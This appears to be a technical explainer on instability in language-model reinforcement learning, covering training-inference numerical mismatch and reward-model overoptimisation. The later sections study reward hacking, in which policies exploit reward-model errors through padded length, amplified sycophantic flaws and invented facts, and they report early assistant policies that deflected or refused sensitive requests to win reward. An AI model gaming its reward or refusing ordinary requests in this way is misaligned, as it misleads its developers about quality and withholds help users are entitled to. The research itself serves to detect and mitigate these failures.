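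### Why there are two programs, and why they disagree

A model writes a response one token at a time, running again after each token, thousands of times over and for many prompts at once. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang make this fast. Training starts from finished responses, so it can process all the tokens of a response in parallel, but it also has to compute gradients and spread the weights and optimiser state over many processors. Frameworks such as FSDP and Megatron handle this. In the simplest arrangement, the training program copies its new weights to the inference engine after every round.

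Both programs compute the same mathematical function, but computers round numbers as they go, so the order of the operations affects the result. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Real programs keep their running sums in a more precise format, which makes such errors smaller but does not remove them.

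*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces the mismatch to two causes. Inference engines and training frameworks use different kernels, the low-level routines that run on the graphics processor. Even a single kernel may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, because it divides the work differently. In a sample sentence from Qwen3-8B, the two programs' outputs were close on most tokens, but at one position they ranked different tokens as most likely. In training batches from Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gap in a batch came close to 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

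The gap is much larger in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router at each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Because each expert is either selected or not, a rounding difference can send the same token through different experts in the two programs. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with an ordinary ("dense") 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. They recorded both programs' log-probabilities for the most likely next tokens at 6,000 positions. The gap exceeded 0.5 for 9.87% of entries in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.003% in the dense one. In the mixture-of-experts model, the two programs chose different experts at an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers, and they agreed at every layer for only 8% of positions.

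Even at those positions, the gaps had about three times the spread of the dense model's. Yu and colleagues therefore conclude that routing greatly amplifies the mismatch but is not its only source. Differences in routing earlier in the response may explain some of the remaining mismatch, but their measurements could not isolate that effect.

### Off-policy before the first update

A policy-gradient method is on-policy when the responses come from the same distribution that the gradient adjusts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) pointed out, with experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, that sampling with vLLM and training with FSDP unintentionally breaks this condition.

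Suppose that at some position the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the sampler gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Both tokens have an advantage of +1, so neither is better than the other. The gradient on A's logit (the raw score behind its probability) is +0.5 each time the sampler draws A and −0.5 each time it draws B. With on-policy sampling, these gradients cancel on average. With the sampler's frequencies, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so the update raises A's probability only because the sampler draws A too often. If both advantages are −1, the average is −0.1, and the update lowers A's probability in the trainer, moving it further from the sampler's 0.6.

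Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this term the drift. Subtracting a group or batch average from the rewards does not remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive at positions on the way to a correct answer and negative after a mistake.

Small gaps in log-probability also add up over a response, because the response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A consistent bias is far more dangerous than larger random errors. Over 1,000 tokens, a constant gap of 0.001 per token adds up to 1, so the two programs' probabilities for the response differ by a factor of e, about 2.7. If the gaps are instead independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, they mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, so the factor is typically about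 1.4. At 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 22,000 for the constant gap and typically about 2.7 for the random gaps.

PPO never computes this product, because its ratio compares single tokens. But the sampler also generated the text before each token, so late in a long response the policy trains on tokens that follow text it would have generated more or less often than the sampler did. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, prove that the resulting gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the response length. Tripling the response length raises this upper bound ninefold, though the actual error may be well below it.

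### Training with the mismatch removed

Collapse has many possible causes, so a mismatch in a failed run is weak evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* (May 2026) tests this more directly by comparing vLLM with a new inference engine, VeXact, and leaving the rest of the training recipe unchanged. VeXact uses the same kernels as the trainer and a fixed order of addition, so the two programs' probabilities match bit for bit, but it runs somewhat slower.

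The first comparison used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method with one update per batch and no clipping, on competition mathematics. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Runs with the dense Qwen3-1.7B showed the same contrast in stability, so the collapse in these runs depended on the numerical mismatch.

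It is less clear how often a natural mismatch is this damaging. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used REINFORCE, on models with 0.6 billion and 30 billion parameters. In its short runs, the natural mismatch was rarely severe enough to reveal differences between the best corrections, so the experiments used a deliberately worsened mismatch.

### Why PPO is exposed too

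PPO's ratio divides a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the old policy. The trainer can recompute the old probability or use the value that the sampler recorded. Suppose the sampler drew a token with a probability of 0.20, but the trainer gives it 0.15. With recomputation, the ratio starts at exactly 1, so the token appears to be on-policy and clipping has no effect on the mismatch. With the recorded value, the ratio starts at 0.75, below the usual lower clipping limit of 0.8. If the advantage is negative, clipping then removes the token's gradient even though the policy has not changed.

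*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tested both recomputed and recorded probabilities on Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, which uses PPO's clipped ratio. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse completely. The ranking was the same with two more seeds and with a small Llama model.

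Using the probabilities recorded during sampling corrects the denominator of PPO's probability ratio, but the trainer still computes the gradient with its own arithmetic, so an update that improves the policy in the trainer may not improve it in the sampler. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the direction opposite to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

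Li and colleagues tested PPO's clipped objective with a sampler in FP8, an 8-bit format that makes the mismatch much larger. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. On-policy training ended at 46.5% accuracy. With four updates per batch, training ended at 26.2% with clipping and 0% without it. A plain policy gradient with one update per batch ended at 26.4%, so clipping limited the damage from the extra updates but not from the mismatch.

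The method Li and colleagues call PPO uses group averages instead of a critic, and the other training experiments described here have no critic either. Their results about the ratio and the source of the responses still apply to full PPO. An accurate critic might even reduce the drift, which is proportional to the expected advantage at each position, by bringing that expectation close to zero. An inaccurate critic would increase the drift. At λ = 1, a constant error in the critic's predictions cancels over many samples only if the responses come from the policy being trained. With the mismatch in the example above, a critic that overestimates by 1.0 at every token produces the −0.1 push on token A.

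The KL penalty also includes the software gap if an implementation takes the policy's log-probabilities from the sampler and the reference model's from the trainer. Li and colleagues measured a total gap of 8.9 nats on long responses with their FP8 sampler, which would shift the reward by 0.45 at β = 0.05. The danger is smaller in classic RLHF because the responses are short. Over 40 tokens, a steady gap of 0.001 nats per token changes the response's probability by only 4%.

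### Weighting or discarding tokens

The most common correction multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, both computed with the model weights that generated the response. In the example with tokens A and B, the ratios are 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the false push on A disappears. The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, describes a version of PPO with separate policies for sampling, for clipping and for the current weights, so it can correct the mismatch with one ratio and limit the update with another.

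Exact weights can be very large where the two programs disagree sharply. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues divided the trainer's probability for each token by the sampler's. The ratio averaged 7, but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few tokens could dominate an update. Yao and colleagues therefore capped the weight. With a cap of 2, a token with a weight of 5 gets a weight of 2, whereas masking would discard it. Their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that capped weights improve training in BF16 and stabilise it even when the sampler uses lower precision. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed correcting whole responses instead, because token weights do not correct the distribution of the preceding text.

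Later tests gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with RLOO advantages and a clipped ratio. Most of the weighting schemes they tried delayed the collapse but made it worse when it came, and only capped token weights prevented it. In the GRPO experiments with VeXact, capping token weights and also rejecting whole responses with a large total mismatch came close to matching the mismatch-free run. The thresholds are hard to choose without such a run for comparison.

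Yu and colleagues compared corrections by training three mixture-of-experts models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three seeds.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
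| Weights capped at a fixed value | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Tokens masked outside a fixed interval | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that depends on confidence | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |

The confidence-dependent cap is Yu and colleagues' own method. The same disagreement about a token's odds changes its weight much more when the token is unlikely than when it is nearly certain, so a fixed cap mainly affects unlikely tokens. Their cap is 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token. It allows a weight of 3.07 at p = 0.1 but only 1.02 at p = 0.99. A fixed cap of 1.13, which truncates about as many tokens, reduced the first model's average to 8.9%, so truncating the wrong tokens can do more harm than leaving the mismatch uncorrected.

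The uncorrected runs all finished with higher scores than their starting models, so the table compares the quality of runs that did not collapse. Several of the differences are about as large as the variation between seeds.

### FP16 in both programs

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposed using FP16 instead of BF16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 has three more binary digits of precision, so its rounding is eight times finer. In FP16, 256 + 1 + 1 gives 258 whichever addition is done first.

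FP16's drawback is that it cannot represent numbers above 65,504, whereas BF16 extends to about 3 × 10^38. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, warn that the narrower range raises the risk of overflow and exploding gradients.

Independent tests of FP16 have been less favourable than the original proposal. Zhang and colleagues repeated their 2026 experiment in FP16, and the run collapsed much as it had in BF16. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, FP16 gained at most 0.3 points over no correction. Both results make sense if finer rounding shrinks the differences between kernels but doesn't make the sampling and training programs choose the same experts or add numbers in the same order.

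### Replaying the expert choices

For mixture-of-experts models, the sampler can record which experts it used for every token at every layer, and the trainer can then send each token through the same experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced this method and identified routing differences as the main source of instability in these models. The paper reported more stable training and better results than earlier methods. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also found that replaying the sampler's routing stabilised training, as did importance weights and clipping.

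*Relax* (2026), a paper about a training system, measures the effects of replay on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Replay reduced the log-probability mismatch by about 38%, but made each step 32% slower in verl and 1.9% slower in the paper's own system. The reward followed the same path with and without replay, so these runs showed no benefit from the smaller mismatch. The uncorrected runs were evidently stable enough already.

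The remaining 62% of the gap is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that the programs disagree even where their routes match. Replay is also limited when the trainer takes several steps on a batch, because the router changes with the other weights and the recorded routes go out of date. *PR2* (2026) therefore tries to predict the router's next choices.

### Lowering the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues reduced the size of the updates instead of changing the software. Their runs with Qwen3-4B-Base used a learning rate of 0.000001 and one gradient step per batch. Validation accuracy collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch rose. A rate ten times lower suppressed the mismatch but slowed early learning, so they looked for a way to start with a higher rate and lower it before the collapse.

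The schedule uses response length to time the learning-rate decay. Around step 110, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The schedule halves the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the step at which this surge occurs, down to a tenth of the starting value. With an interval of 204 steps, the rate falls to half at step 204, a quarter at step 408, and the floor at step 816. The theoretical argument is that halving the rate halves the expected progress of a step but cuts the damage from gradient noise to a quarter.

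The schedule kept the 4-billion-parameter model stable at intervals of 125 and 204 steps, while an interval of 250 only postponed the collapse. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came at step 90 and an interval of 160 worked best. The schedule also kept the FP16 run and a run with masked weights from collapsing. The factor of 1.8 comes from the same two models used to test it, so its value for other models is unknown.

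In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked each update during GRPO runs with FP8 sampling on models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They copied the candidate update to the sampler, estimated whether the sampler's version lagged behind the trainer's, and returned to the previous checkpoint if it did. Average performance and stability improved.

### A fixed defect or a growing one?

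FP16, matched kernels and route replay all rest on the assumption that the mismatch is a software defect that engineers can remove. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that it is an optimisation problem. They hypothesise that noisy updates move the weights into regions where the model amplifies rounding differences. In their account, the larger mismatch then makes the next gradients noisier. Their best evidence is that a lower learning rate reduced the mismatch with the software unchanged.

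The May 2026 experiments with VeXact removed the numerical gap without lowering the learning rate, and the runs stayed stable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that precision is a side issue. It is still consistent with a feedback loop that amplifies rounding differences, since such a loop would have nothing to amplify once the gap was removed.

Yu and colleagues' September measurements show that much of the mismatch exists before any reinforcement learning. On mixture-of-experts weights that had not yet undergone it, the two programs' log-odds for the sampled token already differed by more than 1 for 1.13% of tokens. The measurements also suggest that the mismatch could grow without any change in the software if the policy becomes less certain, because the same numerical error then produces a larger gap in probability. A log-odds difference of 0.3 gives a weight of 1.003 for a token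 with a probability of 0.99, but 1.28 for one with a probability of 0.2. Longer responses also increase Zhang and colleagues' measure, which adds up the gaps over a response, though the surge in length came almost 200 steps before their mismatch rose.

The October study by Li and colleagues is the most direct test of why the disagreement grows during training. They separated the numerical gap from the policy lag, which appears when the sampler keeps using old weights after the trainer has updated its own. With the FP8 sampler, the numerical gap stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout training. With a sampler that kept its initial weights, the lag grew a hundredfold, which suggests that the growth comes from outdated weights.

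That explanation does not fit Zhang and colleagues' runs, which took one step on each fresh batch and so had almost no lag. The October runs were also short, at 40 steps on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues chose them in order to measure runs that had not collapsed. They therefore cannot rule out a rise at step 300, but they do show that a constant gap can cause growing damage. Between steps 20 and 40, the uncorrected FP8 run's distance from on-policy training rose from 1.6 to 12.7 times the normal difference between two on-policy runs.

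Liu and colleagues' GRPO experiments of June 2026 give Zhang and colleagues some support. They subtracted a penalty from a token's advantage when the sampling and training software gave the token different probabilities, and the policy learned to keep the mismatch small. The size of the mismatch must therefore depend partly on what the policy has learned. Penalising even tiny mismatches slowed learning, so they applied the penalty only above a threshold.

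The evidence suggests that these collapses require numerical disagreement, and that the learning rate, the response length and the policy's confidence affect how much harm it does. It is not yet known whether the numerical gap itself grows before a collapse. Researchers could test this by saving checkpoints during a run that fails and having both programs score the same fixed texts at each checkpoint. Because the texts would not change, any widening of the gap would have to come from changes in the weights.

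## When the reward rises and the answers get worse

PPO can make a model worse even when the critic is accurate, the updates are small and the sampling and training software agree. One cause is overoptimisation, in which the policy starts producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model mistakenly gives some of them high scores.

### How training finds the reward model's errors

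*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a standard procedure in which both responses in each comparison come from the fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model therefore learns to rank that model's usual responses. After several hundred updates, the policy may write text that the fine-tuned model would almost never have produced, and the reward model then scores this text without having been trained on human judgements of anything similar.

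Some reward model errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking of responses correct. Random noise is a little worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case where true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, and the other point is noise. A higher score still means a better response on average, so this kind of noise wastes effort but cannot make quality fall.

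Quality falls only if a pattern that held in the training comparisons doesn't hold for other answers. For example, if longer answers were consistently better in the training data, the reward model may score long answers highly even when the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect that this kind of error caused most of the decline in their experiments.

Optimisation also makes a small flaw common. With a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the total reward is

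$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

so each response's original probability grows by a factor that depends exponentially on its score. Suppose that 10% of the starting model's responses contain some flaw, and that the reward model gives them 1 point more than equally good responses without it. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy shows the flaw in 45% of its responses, and at β = 0.25 in 86%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect for flaws that are over-represented among high-scoring responses. The trend can reverse if a few unflawed responses have extremely high scores.

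### Length and other shortcuts

Length is the best-documented shortcut. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO, LoRA and a KL coefficient of 0.04. They used three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack Exchange) and synthetic preferences about dialogue (RLCD). Responses grew longer with all three.

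To separate the effect of length from other improvements, one study sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. It also ran PPO with a reward based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response matches the target length L. OpenAI language models, prompted to imitate human raters, compared the resulting responses with the starting model's.

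| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward and no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |

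On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer responses, and only 2.0% came from other changes. That figure is rough, because few responses had similar lengths before and after PPO. With a KL coefficient of 0.12, which kept the lengths closer, the share from other changes was 15.1%.

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, which suggests that the policy learned little from the reward models that the judges valued, apart from writing longer answers. Even if the judges favour long answers, that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while responses from PPO with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty led the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive text, since repetitive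 filler would have moved it further from the reference model.

The human and synthetic preferences favoured length only slightly. The longer response was the preferred one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The reward models learned almost nothing from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer response. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found something similar in their reward models' worst mistakes. The Chinese model gave high scores to much longer answers with invented facts, and the English model gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information.

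Removing the shortcut was difficult. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the WebGPT responses from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred the resulting model to standard PPO only 45% of the time. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack Exchange, where responses shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation between length and reward, and on WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tried a length correction in DPO-type training. It changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

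Other shortcuts affect only some prompts. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting was an easy way to score well on harmful requests. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the training data, while its helpfulness scores could still improve. Further training could therefore improve one kind of answer while damaging another, and no single checkpoint would be best for both. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

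### A curve with a peak

The PPO models of Singhal and colleagues still outperformed the models they started from. Finding the point where further training does harm requires measuring true quality many times during a run, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for validation. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of these smaller models, the "proxy", with no KL penalty. The gold model scored the policy during training, but PPO did not use those scores.

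The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For PPO, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_g \ln d) \qquad\qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. α and β_g are fitted constants, and β_g is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. The first term, αd, is the gain from optimising a roughly correct score. The second, β_g d ln d, is the loss from exploiting that score's errors, and it grows faster than the first.

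The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta_g \ln d - \beta_g = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta_g - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta_g d^*$$

For example, if α = 1 and β_g = 0.3, then d* = e^2.33 ≈ 10.3. At that point the KL divergence is about 106 nats and the gold score is 0.3 × 10.3 ≈ 3.1.

| KL divergence (nats) | 25 | 50 | 106 | 200 | 400 | 786 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
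| Gold score | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0 |

A run that continues to 400 nats loses about a third of its improvement, and at 786 nats the policy is no better than at the start. An engineer who stopped near 106 nats, or kept a checkpoint from that point, would have the better model, but could not locate the peak from the proxy score.

The curve is also lopsided. At c times the peak distance, the gold score is c(1 − ln c) times its maximum, so half the distance keeps 85% of the best gain and twice the distance keeps only 61%. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the peak came at step 500, a checkpoint from step 250 would therefore be much better than one from step 1,000. Stopping somewhat early loses less of the gain than stopping late, and it saves computing time.

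The position of the peak depends heavily on the reward model. In the PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for every proxy size, while β_g fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small changes in β_g matter because it appears in an exponent. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.25 in the example moves the peak from 106 to 403 nats and raises the best gold score from 3.1 to 5.0. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different ones did. Policy size mattered little, since policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

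Engineers therefore can't use a peak measured in one project to set the limit in another. Huang and colleagues' overoptimised summarisers had drifted to KL divergences of 50 and 85 nats, less than the 106 in the example. A limit from best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, doesn't carry over to PPO either. Even with n = 60,000, best-of-n sampling reaches only about 10 nats, and PPO used far more KL divergence for a similar effect.

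The experiment has limits as a model of real RLHF. The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, so they may have shared errors that humans would notice. The gold labels contained no random disagreement, and the set-up leaves out cases where people's choices fail to reflect what they want. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and say that other settings might show other trends. They chose the formula after trying several shapes, and it cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The rise and fall is better supported than the exact equation. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula described GPT-4's judgements of models trained with DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It fitted much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well.

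### Does a KL penalty do more than stop the run early?

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty protects against overoptimisation by repeating their PPO runs with several penalty coefficients. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with a penalty as without one. The penalty only made the run settle at a smaller divergence, so they liken its effect to early stopping. They add that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

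A rough calculation shows how the penalty coefficient β determines where a run settles. In these runs and those of Bai and colleagues, the score being optimised rose roughly in proportion to d. If it rises by 1 point per unit of d, the total reward is d − βd², which is highest at d = 1/(2β). At β = 0.05 the run settles at d = 10, or 100 nats, almost exactly the peak in the worked example. At β = 0.02 it settles at 625 nats, where the gold score has dropped to 0.9. At β = 0.2 it settles at about 6 nats, well short of the peak, with a gold score of 1.8. At β = 0.001 it would settle at 250,000 nats, so in practice the penalty never stops the run.

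Bai and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001 and wrote that its effect was "likely" very minor, since the KL divergence usually stayed below 100 nats. At 100 nats, the penalty is only 0.1 points. Their results show that PPO could work with almost no penalty in their set-up, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a coefficient fifty times larger.

Zheng and colleagues found the penalty critical to stability and used that larger coefficient, 0.05. They judged stability mainly by the curves for reward, KL divergence, response length and perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its own text). With the penalty, the policy stayed very close to the reference model, so it may never have reached the region where Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

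Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, they needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

| | Policy parameters | Coefficient | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
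| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 0 and several larger values | Gold score at each KL divergence | Same curve, but the run settles earlier |
| Bai and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion | 0.001 | Size of the penalty | Probably very little effect |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion | 0.05 | Training curves | Critical to stability |
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 0.2 | Gold score during training | No overoptimisation, but a worse final model |

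These findings are compatible. A penalty can be essential when the length of a run is fixed, because it keeps the run from going past its peak, but a well-chosen checkpoint from a run without a penalty may do just as well. The human ratings in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* are also consistent with this. Raters disliked the model trained with a coefficient of 0, but comparing finished models cannot show whether an earlier checkpoint from that run would have done as well as the penalised model.

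If the penalty is only a stopping rule, tuning it takes a lot of compute, since every coefficient needs its own run. A single weakly penalised run with regular checkpoints passes through all the same points, provided that it does not collapse first. Lin and colleagues' runs with coefficients below 0.05 did collapse before they reached the best reward, so early stopping might not have helped.

Newer work suggests that the penalty can do more than stop a run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Suppose training reaches the ideal policy for a given β, resets, and reaches the new ideal policy. The exponents add, so the result is the same policy that a fixed reference with half the coefficient would give. In theory, resets should therefore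 match a schedule that lowers β to β/2, β/3 and so on. In practice, the schedule improved on a fixed β, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that each new reference holds the policy near a region where the reward model was already reliable. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarisation, more steps between resets also gave a better gold score at a given KL divergence. How the policy reaches a given distance therefore seems to matter, whereas in the experiments of Gao and colleagues only the distance did.

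Limiting the size of each PPO update does not replace a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a reward for varied output in Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The 2.8-billion-parameter model became severely overoptimised even with a clipping range as small as 0.0001, while runs with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate. The 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached similar KL divergences without the penalty and did not immediately collapse, which is another reason not to copy a KL limit from one model to another.

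### Several reward models instead of one

Another defence is to make the score harder to exploit. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, reasoning that if one model scored a response too highly, the others might not. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five models give one response 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, and all give another response 1.2. The first response has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2, because of a single high score that may be an error. The second has the higher minimum, 1.2 to 0.8, and is also ahead on the mean minus half the variance, 1.2 to 1.07.

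The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models in the main tests had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. Coste and colleagues ran every comparison with correct labels and again with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among human raters. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it in both conditions with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2. With noisy labels, averaging performed best at 0.1, which suggests that it offered less protection than the cautious methods.

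Combining an ensemble with a small penalty worked best in these experiments, but five 7-billion-parameter reward models would take 70 GB of memory by Lambert's estimate. Models trained on the same comparisons also share the faults in those comparisons. If all five have learned to reward length, they will all score a long, empty answer highly, and the error won't show in either the minimum or the variance of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues wrote in the subtitle of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

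A second reward model that isn't used to train the policy can also serve as a check. Bai and colleagues trained a "train" reward model on half of their comparisons and a "test" model on the other half, then ran PPO using only the train model. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the train model's scores were higher. If the train score rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the test score stays at 1.9, most of that increase probably comes from errors peculiar to the train model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

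This check needs no new human labels during the run, but it leaves each reward model with half the data, and Gao and colleagues found that less data makes a reward model easier to exploit. A gap between the scores does not mean that quality has begun to fall, because the test score may still be rising, only more slowly. The two models can also be wrong in the same way, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a gap. Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test, in which people compare checkpoints from different stages of the run.

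### Have better reward models moved the peak?

Reward models in 2026 are far larger than the proxies of 2022, and developers can train them on more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much the extra data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold score achievable by optimising against each trained proxy.

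They also derived an upper limit for a simplified model, in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Δ is the gain in true reward, σ the standard deviation of true reward among responses, K the permitted KL divergence and M the number of comparisons. p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, which determines how far comparisons on one prompt help with another. While K is smaller than the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can bring further gains. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data limit the gain, and extra optimisation can only exploit errors.

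With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the data support a divergence of about 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons raise that to 8.7 nats but increase the largest possible gain by only 17%. These numbers describe ideal selection among responses, not PPO, which uses much larger divergences.

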